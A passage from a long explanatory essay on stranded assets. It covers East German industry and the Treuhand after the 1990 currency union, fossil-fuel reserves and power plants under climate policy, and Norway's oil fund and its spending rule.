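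These conditions reduced the sale prices, as the oil-only rule had reduced bids for the Big Inch pipelines. The conditions may still have saved public money. Akerlof and colleagues estimated that moving a typical worker from unemployment into a job improved the government's budget by 79% of that worker's pay.

### Bad plant or a bad exchange rate?

Many Germans blamed the collapse on the planners, who had left behind worn-out equipment, too many workers and products that people abandoned as soon as they could. Others blamed the terms of unification. The political scientist Wolfgang Seibel, quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, calculated that the one-to-one conversion raised the value of the GDR's currency by about 400% and destroyed any medium-term competitiveness East German firms had. Busch calls the union an economic policy failure in the subtitle of *Die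 Währungsunion am 1. Juli 1990*.

The planners' export figures support part of each argument. Exporters spent an average of 3.73 marks to earn one DM, so the average exporter would have broken even if a DM had cost 3.73 marks on the open market. That average therefore does not prove that East German industry was hopeless. But no exchange rate can explain why Pentacon needed three times as many marks as its sister company to earn the same DM. Some factories were far worse than others at making things that foreigners would pay for.

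Akerlof and colleagues also estimated that a 50% cut in labour costs would have made Kombinate employing 36.6% of industrial workers viable, and that a 75% cut would have raised the share to 77.2%. Labour, including the labour in goods that firms bought from each other, accounted for about two-thirds of running costs. Halving its cost would therefore have reduced the average running cost from DM 1.84 to about DM 1.23 per DM earned, and a 75% cut would have reduced it to about DM 0.93.

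Most of the plant was thus usable at a low enough wage. That wage would have been about twice the Polish average but very low by German standards, since East Germans already earned only about half as much as West Germans. Poland had also opened its economy to trade, and it had a trade surplus. Its output per person had been 47% of the GDR's, while its average wage at the time of currency union was only 13% of the East German one.

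The pay rises of 1990 mattered less than the conversion rate. Without the final wage adjustment in the table, the average running cost would have been about DM 1.56 instead of DM 1.84, so the average Kombinat would still have lost money. Pohl, an economist writing for the World Bank, blamed high East German pay on the wage agreements of 1991, not the conversion rate. Those agreements may have deterred later investment, but they cannot have caused the fall in output in July 1990.

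Lower wages would not have restored demand. Between July and November 1990, exports to countries other than West Germany were still at 88.5% of their level a year earlier, while industrial output had roughly halved. Long-term contracts and subsidies kept these exports going, often at a loss. An exported Wartburg car sold for DM 7,600 and cost DM 14,400 to make. East German shoppers were not bound by such contracts, and when they stopped buying East German goods, even firms with low costs would have suffered.

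It is also doubtful whether the government could have kept wages low. Pohl thought that much lower pay would have led to heavy migration and a shortage of skilled workers. Akerlof and colleagues tested this with a survey in February 1991. About 85% of working respondents said that if they lost their job, they would wait for a comparable one in the East, and those who expected a larger pay rise in the West were no more willing to move. This suggests that unemployment would drive more people away than low wages would. But people who said they would stay might still have left, and by 1991 East Germans already had the Deutsche Mark, which many had threatened to leave to get.

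The planners had left industry with low productivity, and the currency conversion rate turned that weakness into immediate losses. Better terms could have kept more of the plant in use for longer, though probably not at anything close to its value in the GDR's accounts.

### How the Treuhand chose firms and buyers

Critics also accused the Treuhand of closing good firms, selling others too cheaply and favouring West German companies that wanted to eliminate competitors. The agency worked in a hurry, and its headquarters needed about 2,000 specialists within a few months, when large West German banks had no more than 25 privatisation experts each. By the end of 1994 it had privatised almost 60% of its firms and liquidated about 30%. Most of the rest went to former owners or local governments.

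Mergele and colleagues tested these accusations by linking the Treuhand's records to surveys of 6,190 firms. They measured productivity by revenue per worker, usually in 1991. The Treuhand privatised fewer than 40% of the least productive firms and about 70% of the most productive. It also sold productive firms sooner. A firm with 10% higher revenue per worker sold for roughly 4% more.

This could simply mean that investors wanted the better firms. To find out whether the Treuhand could recognise them too, Mergele and colleagues used 588 ratings from its committee of outside consultants, who graded firms from one to six during its first year. The Treuhand eventually privatised about 80% of the firms with the best grade and about half of those with the worst. They also used machine learning to estimate that the ten-year survival rate would have been about the same if the Treuhand had chosen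 firms purely by productivity. The headquarters did better than this rule, and the regional branches, which had less information and fewer resources, did worse.

The Treuhand therefore distinguished productive firms from unproductive ones reasonably well, but it may still have sold all of them too cheaply. If every price had been half as high, the productive firms would still have sold for more. Mergele and colleagues say that judging the prices would require detailed balance sheets and the competing bids. Nearly every firm in the country was for sale at once, and East Germans had little money to buy them. A shortage of suitable buyers can reduce prices substantially, as it did in the aerospace auctions.

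The productivity figures do not settle the dispute over currency union either. Most date from 1991, so they already reflect the customers and revenue that firms lost after July 1990. A firm's productivity might be low because its machines were poor or because its market had just disappeared.

The evidence weighs against the claim that West German buyers commonly bought firms to close them. By 1995 West German investors owned 51% of the privatised firms in the sample, with 68% of the jobs, according to *Treuhand Sold Productive Firms Mainly to West German Buyers*, a summary from ZEW, one of the research institutes involved. In the 2023 analysis, their firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to survive for twenty years than comparable firms with other owners. West German buyers may have picked firms whose better prospects didn't show in the productivity figures, but widespread closures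 to remove competitors should have lowered the survival rate.

About half of the privatised firms were still operating after twenty years, although all but the most productive had cut their staff by more than half. Many of these firms owed their survival to new capital. Buyers had promised the Treuhand that they would invest DM 211 billion, about three times what they paid for the firms. A factory still open in 2014 might therefore have kept its name, its site and some of its workers, but few of the machines that the planners had counted.

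## Fossil-fuel reserves and power plants under climate policy

Owners of coal, oil and gas have known for decades that governments might stop them from selling much of what they own, whereas East Germany's factories had less than five months' notice of the currency union. The carbon dioxide from burning these fuels warms the planet, and governments have agreed to limit the warming. If they enforce that limit, owners will have to leave a large part of their known reserves in the ground and close many power plants early.

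This would be a goal change, although a technology change is also under way as solar panels, batteries and electric cars become cheaper. Most of the possible loss is still in the future, so this case depends on forecasts far more than the cases of the canals and the war plants do.

### Unburnable reserves

Warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount people have emitted. A limit on warming therefore implies a limit on future emissions, which scientists call a carbon budget. *Unburnable Carbon* (2011), a report by the London think tank Carbon Tracker, compared this budget with the fuel that companies and governments already owned.

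The Potsdam Institute, a German research centre, calculated that the world could emit 886 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 and still have an 80% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Emissions in the first decade used up 321 billion tonnes, leaving 565 billion. Burning all proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release 2,795 billion tonnes, nearly five times as much. About four-fifths of them were therefore *unburnable reserves*, meaning reserves that people could not burn within the limit on warming.

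Two hundred large listed companies owned reserves that would release 745 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if burned. Carbon Tracker calculated that they could burn only enough to release 149 billion tonnes if every owner had to leave the same share in the ground. Governments would be unlikely to divide the carbon budget so evenly, because oil earns several times as much as coal per tonne of carbon dioxide and is harder to replace in aircraft than coal is in power stations.

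Dan Welsby and colleagues at University College London later estimated, in a 2021 *Nature* study, how much of each fuel would have to stay in the ground for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The shares were 90% for coal and nearly 60% for oil and gas, according to *Stranded assets could exact steep costs on fossil energy producers and investors* (Dwortzan, 2022).

The budget has since shrunk. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 130 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2026 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, a little more than three years of emissions at the 2025 rate. The equivalent budget at the start of 2020 was 500 billion tonnes. People emitted about 250 billion tonnes over the next six years, and most of the remaining reduction came from revised estimates of how other pollutants affect the temperature.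 At the current pace, human-induced warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030.

A looser limit would let owners burn much more of the fuel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimated a budget of 1,350 billion tonnes from 2020 for an even chance of staying within 2°C. The same deductions would leave about 980 billion. A budget of 130 billion tonnes would let owners burn about 5% of the reserves that existed in 2011, and 980 billion would let them burn about 35%. This comparison is rough because reserves have changed since then and land clearing uses up some of the budget. But the amount of stranded fuel depends on which limit governments choose and whether they enforce it.

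So far they have not enforced either. Carbon Tracker warned in 2011 that, if energy use continued to grow as projected, the world would use up its carbon budget in 16 years. Emissions have roughly followed that projection, so the owners sold the fuel, and they kept looking for more. The British research centre CCCEP reported in *$674 billion annual spend on 'unburnable' fossil fuel assets* (2013) that this sum had been spent in one year on finding and developing new reserves, and warned that a decade of such spending would waste over $6 trillion. The world burned more fossil fuel in 2025 than in 2013, so much of what that money developed presumably found buyers.

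### What a field loses when sales end early

Fuel in the ground earns nothing until somebody sells it, so its price today depends on the profits that buyers expect. Semieniuk and Holden (2022), writing with eight colleagues in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, measure stranding as a change in those expectations. They take the profits that investors expected before the change, subtract the profits they expect afterwards, and discount the difference in each year:

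stranded value = sum over all years t of (profit expected before − profit expected after) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors want in exchange for waiting and taking the risk.

Suppose an oil field will earn $10 million a year for 30 years. At a discount rate of 5%, those profits are worth about $154 million today. If a new law stops sales after ten years, the remaining profits are worth about $77 million, half the original value. At a discount rate of 10%, the law reduces the field's value from about $94 million to $61 million, a loss of 35%. The law removes two-thirds of the profits in both cases, but the higher rate gives the lost years less weight.

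| Sales stop after | Share of profits lost | Loss of value at 5% | Loss of value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 67% | 50% | 35% |
| 20 years | 33% | 19% | 10% |

Distant policy therefore has little effect on today's prices, especially if investors doubt that it will happen. If they think there is a 25% chance that sales will stop after 20 years, the field loses only about 2.4% of its value at a discount rate of 10%, and oil shares can move by that much in a day.

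Discounting also means that four-fifths of the world's reserves may be a much smaller share of their owners' wealth. At the 2011 emission rate, burning all the reserves Carbon Tracker counted would have taken about 93 years. A dollar of profit 40 years away is worth 14 cents today at a 5% discount rate and 2 cents at 10%. Much of the unburnable fuel would therefore have been worth very little in 2011 even without any climate laws.

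The loss can still come suddenly, perhaps decades before the last sale, if investors all become convinced within the same week that policy will be strict. An owner who expects this can sell early and hold a diversified portfolio instead, as Norway does by putting its oil income into a fund.

*Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (Rhoden, 2026) calculates the carbon price at which closing becomes the better choice for each of 850 European power plant units. When the price moves unpredictably, it has to be about a tenth higher to close the same plants, even if the uncertainty doesn't change the expected price. For example, a plant that would close at a steady price of €100 a tonne would stay open until an uncertain one reached about €110. Closing is hard to undo, so an owner who thinks the price might fall has a reason to wait.

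### Estimates from $0.16 trillion to $30.6 trillion

Semieniuk and Holden applied the discounted-profit method to 43,439 oil and gas assets. In their main scenario, investors expect the policies of 2019 to continue, which would lead to 3.5°C of warming. In 2022 they suddenly realise that the European Union and East Asia will meet their emissions targets, which would hold warming to about 2°C. The assets lose $1.4 trillion in value, counting 15 years of profits discounted at 6%.

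The loss is uneven because lower demand reduces the price of oil. Expensive fields stop covering their costs, while cheap ones in the Middle East can stay profitable and gain market share. The United States and Russia each lose about $300 billion at the fields themselves, but Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Iran each lose less than $50 billion. Low-cost producers make windfall profits in the first year as they sell their oil faster.

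Semieniuk and Holden then traced the losses through a network of 1.8 million companies to the people and governments that ultimately owned the assets. Sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, account for 39% of the losses, but owners in the OECD bear 55.5%. Britain's share is nine times as large when losses are assigned by company headquarters as when they are assigned by oil field. Governments bear about a third of the losses, and private individuals bear more than half, partly through their pensions. At 239 companies, the losses exceed the shareholders' entire stake, so lenders could lose money too.

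Other estimates range from about a tenth of this figure to more than twenty times as much:

| What owners could lose | Policy assumed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining investment in coal power plants, 2025–2034 | 1.5°C limit | $0.16 trillion |
| Investment in power plants in the US, Asia Pacific and Europe | 2°C limit | $0.5 trillion |
| Profits from oil and gas extraction over 15 years | About 2°C | $1.4 trillion |
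| Carbon costs that power plants cannot pass on to customers | 1.5°C limit | $1.9 trillion |
| Fossil-fuel assets up to 2040 | Governments meet their plans and targets | $2.28 trillion |
| Value of unused coal, oil and gas up to 2050 | Paris pledges to net zero by 2050 | $21.5–30.6 trillion |

The estimates vary mostly because the researchers count different things. The $0.16 trillion figure from *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) covers only coal plants and only ten years. It also measures the money invested in the plants, whereas Semieniuk and Holden count the profits that owners expected to earn. Angelika von Dulong of Berlin's Humboldt University also used capital costs to reach the $0.5 trillion estimate, according to GTR's *Pursuing warming target could strand US$500bn in power sector assets*. Expected profits can be worth much more than the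 original investment, as they were for holders of Loughborough canal shares.

The largest estimate, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures the value of fuel that nobody would produce. Much of that value would have gone to workers and suppliers. Semieniuk and Holden found that the revenue lost to those groups was on average four times the lost profit. MIT also compared each scenario with a world that has no climate policy. Even in the mildest scenario, where governments keep only their first pledges under the Paris Agreement, $21.5 trillion of fuel goes unused. Reaching net zero emissions by 2050 adds only $9.1 trillion to that. Investors who already expected governments to keep the Paris pledges would never have paid for the first $21.5 trillion, so they could not lose it.

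A single assumption can also dominate the result. The estimate of $1.9 trillion comes from *Ownership of power plants stranded by climate mitigation*, a study of 16,438 fossil-fired generators by Robert Fofrich Navarro and colleagues, which Tocco's *A $770 Billion Climate Cost Lands on just 25 Power Companies* (2026) summarises. Carbon prices high enough to limit warming to 1.5°C would cost the operators $18.9 trillion, and the researchers assume that customers would pay 90% of this through higher electricity bills. The other 10% is the stranded value. The estimate would halve to about $0.9 trillion if customers paid 95%, and rise to $2.8 trillion if they paid 85%. Under a 2°C limit, with customers still paying 90%, it is only $0.5 trillion.

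The figure of $2.28 trillion is from a 2025 report by the UK Sustainable Investment and Finance Association and the analysts Transition Risk Exeter. Professional Pensions reported that the amount at risk had "almost doubled" from $1.4 trillion in five years as companies kept investing, but the increase is 63%. According to the report, some assets would be stranded even if warming reached 2.5°C to 2.9°C, because cheaper clean technology would cut demand for fossil fuels without stricter policy.

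None of these figures measures the loss to society as a whole. A strict policy would reduce owners' profits, but it would also prevent damage from climate change, which the 2025 report estimates at $12.5 trillion by 2050 if warming is on course for 2.5°C to 2.9°C. The estimates for fuel and for power plants also overlap, because a coal mine and the power station that burns its coal may depend on revenue from the same customers. Adding the two estimates together would therefore overstate the loss.

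### Old plants, young plants and other uses

Closing an old power plant strands less value than closing a new one. The civil engineer Emily Grubert multiplied the capacity of each American fossil-fuel plant by its remaining years of normal life. Only about 15% of these "capacity-years" would be left by 2035, according to Canary Media's *Study: Decarbonizing U.S. electricity by 2035 could cost less than expected*. Closing every plant that year would therefore strand fairly little. Coal plants in China and India are newer, with an average age under 15 years when weighted by capacity. Fofrich Navarro and colleagues estimate that China alone would lose about $1 trillion under a 1.5°C limit.

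Owners can convert some power plants to burn other fuels, or fit equipment that captures the carbon dioxide. Conversion can save some plants, but it leaves far more capacity than the carbon budget allows. In *Plant conversions and abatement technologies cannot prevent stranding of power plant assets*, Lu, Cohen and colleagues (2022) found that even with carbon capture and plant-based fuels in wide use, keeping warming below 2°C would strand 267,000 terawatt-hours of generation, about ten times what the world produces in a year.

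Fuel in the ground has a few uses besides burning. China used more coal to make chemicals in 2026 because the oil normally used had become expensive, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict* (2026). But turning coal into chemicals also releases a lot of carbon dioxide, and the chemical industry could use only a small part of the world's coal. As with the shell-loading plants, the alternative use is far too small for the amount of capital.

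### The coal bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016

American coal companies have already suffered large losses, caused more by cheap natural gas than by climate policy. Patriot Coal, Walter Energy and Alpha Natural Resources filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in 2015. Arch Coal followed in January 2016, and Peabody Energy, the country's largest coal producer, in April.

Fracking, which releases gas by cracking rock with high-pressure water, had greatly increased American gas production. The average price of gas fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to about $2.60 in 2015, and power companies could switch fuels by running their gas plants more and their coal plants less. *Can Coal Make a Comeback?* (2017), by Trevor Houser, Jason Bordoff and Peter Marsters of Columbia University, attributed 49% of the fall in American coal consumption to cheaper gas, 26% to weaker-than-expected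 electricity demand and 18% to renewable energy.

That leaves about 7% for everything else, including environmental rules. Governments also subsidised renewable energy or required power companies to buy it, so policy in the broad sense might account for as much as a quarter of the fall. The true share is probably lower, because power companies would have built some of the wind farms anyway.

The coal companies had also borrowed heavily to expand. Peabody paid about $5 billion in 2011 for Macarthur Coal, an Australian company that sold coal mainly to steelmakers, while China's steel industry was booming. By early 2016 the price of steelmaking coal had fallen by about three-quarters. Houser and colleagues traced more than half of the decline in American coal companies' revenue between 2011 and 2015 to markets abroad, where American climate policy had little influence.

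The Clean Power Plan, the most important federal climate rule of the time, had not yet required any plant to cut its emissions when the Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016. Peabody, which had supported the legal challenge, still went bankrupt two months later. A separate rule on mercury pollution did push some old coal plants to close from 2015. Investors may also have paid less for coal shares because they expected stricter climate policy later. Coal consumption figures don't measure that effect, so they may understate how much policy hurt shareholders.

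Most of the mines kept operating through the bankruptcies. Peabody's old shareholders lost everything when the company emerged in 2017, and its creditors and new investors took over a business with much less debt. The price of steelmaking coal had more than tripled during 2016, after China limited the number of days its mines could operate, so the old shareholders missed a recovery in the mines' value. The bankruptcies are good evidence that investors can lose large sums on fossil fuels, but they don't show much about what would happen if people deliberately stopped burning coal.

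### When a well becomes a liability

An oil or gas well can end up worth less than nothing because its owner normally has a legal duty to plug it with cement when production ends. An unplugged well can leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Daniel Raimi and colleagues examined about 19,500 wells for *Decommissioning Orphaned and Abandoned Oil and Gas Wells* (2021). The median cost was about $20,000 for plugging alone and $76,000 for plugging and restoring the surrounding land. A few wells cost more than $1 million each.

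Suppose a well earns $10,000 a year and will cost $76,000 to close. If it has ten years left, its profits are worth about $61,000 today at a discount rate of 10%, and the closing cost is worth about $29,000, so the well is worth $32,000. If a new policy ends production after three years, the owner collects fewer years of profit and pays for closure sooner. The profits are then worth about $25,000 and the closing cost $57,000, so the well is worth minus $32,000.

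An owner in this position has good reasons to keep pumping a little oil, so that the well doesn't legally count as abandoned, or to sell it to a smaller company that might go bankrupt before cleanup is due. If the owner goes bankrupt without having set aside enough money, the public pays. In 2021, Congress provided $4.7 billion to clean up wells without a solvent owner. At $76,000 per well, that would cover about 62,000 wells, but the Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the United States has more than two million unplugged abandoned wells.

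The loss can exceed the total paid for the asset, as at East German factories with polluted soil. Lenders, taxpayers and people living nearby then bear the rest.

### A decision that governments can reverse

A government can revive demand for coal by dropping a rule or delaying a deadline, whereas a law against railways could not have restored the canals' monopoly for long. Recent American policy has gone further than relaxing rules and has kept plants open that their owners had planned to close.

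The owner of the 64-year-old J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan had planned to close it in May 2025, but the Energy Department ordered the plant to keep running, saying the region needed it to avoid blackouts. A federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the department had exceeded its authority. In November the department issued its seventh order for the plant and asked the full court to rehear the case, as Daly (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay open past retirement*.

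The owner has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* (Walton, 2026). That is about $550,000 a day over the 18 months since the first order. Environmental groups, which put the daily cost slightly higher, say there is no evidence that the plant has ever prevented a blackout. They estimate that such orders have cost electricity customers in six states more than $600 million in total. At the end of November, the US Department of Energy extended the orders to a coal plant in Florida (*Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida*, 2026).

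The administration has also repealed limits on greenhouse gases from power plants and announced nearly $700 million of support for coal plants and coal exports. Some utilities postponed closures on their own as electricity demand began to grow again, partly because of new data centres. Georgia Power, for example, had planned to close a coal unit at its Scherer plant by the end of 2028 but now intends to run it into the 2030s.

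Despite these delays, the plants may not have regained their old value. Campbell stays open because the government requires it to and its customers pay the cost, so its continued operation is weak evidence of what a buyer would offer for it. The orders also last only a few months each. An owner who can't tell whether a plant will be running next year has little reason to modernise it, and also can't close it and reuse the site.

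Coal demand was expected to fall slightly in 2026, but the conflict in the Middle East disrupted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and countries burned more coal instead. The IEA now forecasts a rise of 1.2%, to a record 8.94 billion tonnes. The same crisis may reduce demand for oil and gas in the long run, because many importing countries are switching to electricity for security. Evans (2026) describes both trends in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*.

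The agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* illustrates how much depends on politics. Its scenarios start from the same energy system and differ mainly in what governments do next. In the 2025 edition, oil demand peaks at 102 million barrels a day in 2030 if governments carry out their stated plans, according to Gas Outlook. If they keep only the laws already in place, demand reaches 113 million barrels a day by 2050, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an American group that favours fossil fuels. An investor deciding whether to develop an expensive oil field would want to know which scenario to expect, but can't learn that from geology.

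Evans reports that the 2026 edition's main scenarios have changed little since then, despite the crisis. Global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Warming could return to 1.5°C by 2100 only after decades above that level, with a peak of 1.7°C. Beer (2026) reports in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* that demand for fossil fuels falls only gradually in four of the outlook's five possible futures. Investors who doubted in 2011 that governments would enforce the carbon budget have been right so far. The reserves are still at risk, because a later government could act quickly, and after a long delay it would have fewer years to cut emissions gradually.

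### Owners who can defend the old goal

Fossil-fuel owners have more influence over whether their assets remain useful than any shareholders in an East German Kombinat would have had. Such shareholders could not have stopped East Germans from buying Western goods. Canal companies had some influence too when they opposed railway bills in Parliament, but they used it mainly to get a better price. Coal owners can campaign to altogether prevent the change in goals that would strand their assets.

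Concentrated ownership makes this more likely. *Concentration of asset owners exposed to power sector stranded assets* (von Dulong, 2023) cites earlier research in which owners who stood to lose from a policy opposed it fiercely. Fofrich Navarro and colleagues found that ten companies could together lose about $0.5 trillion under a 1.5°C limit, or $50 billion each on average. For a company facing that loss, spending $500 million on lobbying would pay off if it reduced the chance of the policy by more than one percentage point. Far more people would benefit from a cooler climate, but each has much less reason to spend money on influencing the policy.

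This calculation fits a private company better than a state-owned one. Many of the most exposed owners are Chinese state companies, so the government that would set the policy would also bear much of the loss. It could decide the loss was worthwhile, but would still have to deal with the companies' managers, workers and lenders. Von Dulong also asks whether owners who hold renewable energy as well as coal have less reason to resist a strict policy, since it could make their renewable assets more valuable even as their coal assets lose value.

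Governments can weaken opposition to climate policy by compensating owners for their losses. Germany agreed to pay the energy companies RWE and LEAG up to €4.35 billion in compensation for ending their use of lignite, an especially polluting type of coal. Such payments may also encourage owners elsewhere to keep their plants and wait for a similar offer.

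## Norway's oil fund: saving first and deciding later

Like the world's oil companies, Norway owned oil, but its government began exchanging it for other wealth long before most investors had heard of a carbon budget. It made the first transfer to its oil fund in May 1996, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Returns*. The fund's official name is the Government Pension Fund Global, and the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Energy Stocks in the Government Pension Fund Global* (2019) describes it as a source of welfare funding for future generations. Norwegians had settled roughly who should benefit and how fast to spend the money, but they left later parliaments to choose what to buy.

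Norway sold its oil while people still wanted to burn it and kept the proceeds in a form that it could later spend on almost anything. It never had to find a new use for the oil, unlike the owners of canals and shell-loading plants, who put their money into one use and had to look for another when it ended.

### From the seabed to 7,100 companies

The state earns most of its oil money by taxing the companies that operate offshore and by owning stakes in their fields. The law requires the government to transfer the state's entire net cash flow from petroleum to the fund, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* (2022). Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money abroad. In mid-2026 about 72% of the fund was in shares, 26% in bonds and the rest in property and renewable energy, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market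 value*. The fund had stakes in about 7,100 companies and owned, on average, 1.5% of every listed company in the world. It is not allowed to own more than 10% of any listed company, except property companies.

Only Parliament can move money from the fund to the government's budget. Since 2001, a rule has said that these withdrawals should, over time, match the fund's expected real return (its return after inflation). Governments assumed a real return of 4% a year at first and have assumed 3% since 2017. If the fund earns 3%, withdrawing 3% a year preserves its purchasing power indefinitely, while withdrawing 4% shrinks it by about 1% a year, or about two-fifths over 50 years.

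The government lowered the figure because two public commissions and Norges Bank expected lower returns, according to a Norwegian Government announcement. One of the commissions also wanted spending to rise more gradually (Norwegian School of Economics, *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule*).

The percentage is a long-run guide. The government can withdraw more in a recession, and after a large change in the fund's value it should adjust its spending over several years.

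Recent governments have stayed below 3%. For 2027 the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). In November a four-party budget deal added 7.4 billion, which raises the total to about 2.8% of the fund's value at the end of September. The deal includes cheaper public transport, dental care for people over 75 and a diesel tax cut, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026), and nobody had to predict in 1996 that Norwegians would want these things.

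### Two-thirds of the value came from investment returns

At the end of September 2026 the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, or more than $2 trillion. That was 670 billion kroner less than three months earlier, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026).

At the end of June, the fund held 22,683 billion kroner. Investment returns accounted for 15,210 billion of that, or 67%. The state had paid in 5,509 billion more than it took out, and the remaining 1,965 billion came from changes in exchange rates. A weaker krone makes foreign shares worth more kroner, but it doesn't let Norway buy more abroad. The fund's return averaged 6.64% a year from 1998 to 2025, before inflation. At that rate, money invested at the start would have grown sixfold.

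The 67% partly reflects a choice about how to count. In most years the government earns more from oil than it needs for the budget, and it sends the fund only the difference. The fund's accounts therefore show no withdrawals between 2022 and mid-2026, although the government spent hundreds of billions of kroner of oil money each year. This method counts the money Norway spent as oil income and the returns as savings, which makes the returns look as important as possible.

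Oil income has also masked investment losses in some years. In 2022 the fund's investments lost 1,637 billion kroner, yet the fund ended the year slightly larger than it began. War in Europe had made Norwegian gas very expensive, so the state paid in 1,090 billion, and a weaker krone raised the value of the fund's foreign investments when measured in kroner. By 2025 the state's payment had fallen to 327 billion, enough to cover only a fifth of a loss that size.

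### Should an oil country own oil shares?

Norway's oil fund invests broadly, so it owns shares in oil companies. In November 2017 Norges Bank advised the government to drop them. The bank had mostly considered the fund alone in its earlier advice, but its *Investment strategy for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2017) covered everything the state owned whose value depended on the oil price.

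| The state's oil wealth in 2017 | Approximate value, billion kroner | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Future oil and gas revenue | 4,000 | 86% |
| Oil and gas shares in the fund | 320 | 7% |
| Shares in the oil company Statoil, now Equinor | 320 | 7% |

Norges Bank gave the first figure directly. The other two follow from its statements that the fund was worth about twice the future revenue, that oil and gas shares made up about 4% of the fund, and that the Statoil stake was worth about as much as those shares.

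If the price of oil fell permanently by 100 kroner a barrel, Norway's future oil revenue would lose more than half its value, and oil shares would probably do badly at the same time. Over the long run, oil shares had earned about as much as the whole stock market, so Norway could give them up without expecting to earn less. Norges Bank stressed that it was not predicting the price of oil or judging the industry's future.

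In the third quarter of 2026, the fund's shares barely moved overall, but its energy shares rose more than those in any other sector. A fund without oil shares would have missed that gain. But oil shares tend to do well when the oil price rises. A higher price also makes Norway's North Sea oil more valuable, so this is when the country needs the gain least.

The government asked a group of experts for a second opinion, and they recommended keeping the shares. They agreed that oil shares follow the oil price more closely than other shares do, but found that oil shares mostly follow the general market. They estimated that if the oil price fell permanently, a fund without energy shares would make up only about 1% of the state's lost income.

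Norges Bank and the experts could both be right. The bank had found a way to reduce the risk at almost no cost, but the reduction was small because six-sevenths of the state's oil wealth was still in the ground. The experts thought it was too small to justify abandoning the policy of investing broadly. The Ministry of Finance also worried that excluding energy companies for the sake of the climate would make it harder to keep other political aims out of the fund.

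In March 2019 the government chose a narrower version, in which the fund would sell only its shares in companies that specialised in finding and producing oil and gas. The fund held about 70 billion kroner of shares in 134 such companies, less than 2% of the oil wealth in the table. Parliament agreed that June, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Phaseout of exploration and production companies from the GPFG* (2019). The fund kept its stakes in companies such as Shell and ExxonMobil, which also refine and sell oil, as Solsvik (2019) reported in *Norway Sovereign Fund to Divest E&P Firms*. The ministry expected companies outside the renewable energy business to build most of the new wind and solar capacity owned by listed firms, and it wanted the fund to share in that growth.

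### The oil, the platforms and the engineers

The government could have removed much more risk by selling its shares in Equinor or its direct stakes in the oil fields. It had no plans to do either, and its petroleum policy stayed the same, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Excludes exploration and production companies from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2019). Norway continued to develop its own oil while the fund sold its shares in exploration and production companies.

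Oil still in the ground can become fund money only as fast as companies extract it. In 2019 the ministry expected them to extract about 60% of the remaining value over the next decade or so. The state could get the money sooner by selling its right to the future income, but a buyer who also feared a fall in the oil price would pay less.

The equipment is harder to convert than the oil. A platform stands over one field, and when that field closes, the platform's owner is more likely to pay to remove it than to find another use for it. The state bears much of that loss because it owns part of many fields and taxes the profits of the rest.

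Many Norwegians also work in the industry or for its suppliers on land. They can't diversify their careers as the state diversified its oil, because a drilling engineer can't exchange part of their training for training in another field. The ministry acknowledged that a permanent fall in oil income would hurt production and employment, but said other industries might grow, depending partly on whether the krone weakened and made Norwegian exports cheaper. The experience of California's aerospace workers suggests that skills may keep more of their value than machines do. The fund can help pay for the adjustment, but it doesn't make anyone's skills easier to transfer.

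### Protecting the fund from its owners

A large fund with no fixed purpose is tempting to spend, and Norway's rules limit that temptation in several ways. The government can't hold back oil income for a favourite project, because the law requires all of it to go into the fund. Parliament must approve any withdrawal, and the 3% rule gives politicians a simple number to defend or attack. Investing abroad also makes it harder to use the fund to rescue a failing local employer.

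None of this binds a determined parliament, which approves withdrawals and can also abandon the rule. The rule has lasted because most parties support it, and the change in 2017 made it stricter. But it limits spending as a percentage of the fund, and the fund has grown. Three percent of it was about 240 billion kroner in 2017 and 660 billion in September 2026. Governments can therefore keep to the rule while depending more and more on the fund, which was due to cover 26.8% of budget spending in 2026, according to the Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* (2025).

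If the fund lost 30% of its value, the rule would allow withdrawals of about 460 billion kroner a year, roughly 150 billion less than the 2027 budget takes. Closing that gap would mean raising taxes by that amount or cutting about 7% of all government spending. Economists at the International Monetary Fund warned in 2025 that a large fall could force Norway into sudden cuts or excessive withdrawals. They recommended strengthening the rules, partly because spending tends to rise in good times.

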